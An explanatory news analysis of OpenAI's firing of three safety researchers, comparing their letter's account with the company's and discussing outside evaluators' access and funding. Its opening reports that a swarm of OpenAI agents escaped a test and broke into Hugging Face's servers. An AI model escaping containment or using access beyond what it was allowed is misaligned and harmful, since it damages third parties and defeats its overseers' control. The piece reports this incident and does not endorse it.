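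In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Redwood Research took part. About a month after their report came out, OpenAI fired three of its own safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, which they posted on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said they had acted within the company's norms. Their account of the reasons, from the letter and their posts, is as follows:

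| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the break-in | Talking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets, and he kept his managers informed |
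| Wang | Co-led work on arguments for a system's safety | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accident within minutes |

OpenAI, however, said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep embedding outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion of safety.

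Outsiders cannot determine which account is right. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, and METR declined to comment to NPR. The three employees gave details that OpenAI could contradict, which makes their account somewhat more credible. But they were defending their reputations, and Wang's case, which involved an executive's inbox, does not fit neatly with the claim that OpenAI was punishing people for talking to METR.

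Balesni wrote publicly that he believed OpenAI fired the employees for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, and he called the stated reasons a pretext. OpenAI alleged misconduct but accepted the employees' recommendations, so it did not use the allegation to dismiss their views on safety. It offered no evidence for the allegation.

Even if OpenAI's account is true, the way it fired the three employees may discourage others from talking to outsiders. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. The letter asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside groups, which would help whichever account is right.

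The outside evaluators depend on the companies too. METR could investigate the break-in because OpenAI let it see internal records. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Some of that money would probably reach the organizations that audit those companies. Coefficient has tried to limit this conflict of interest by donating its stakes in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity.

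On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Outsiders will find it easier to check whether the evaluators get that access than to check why the company fired three people.
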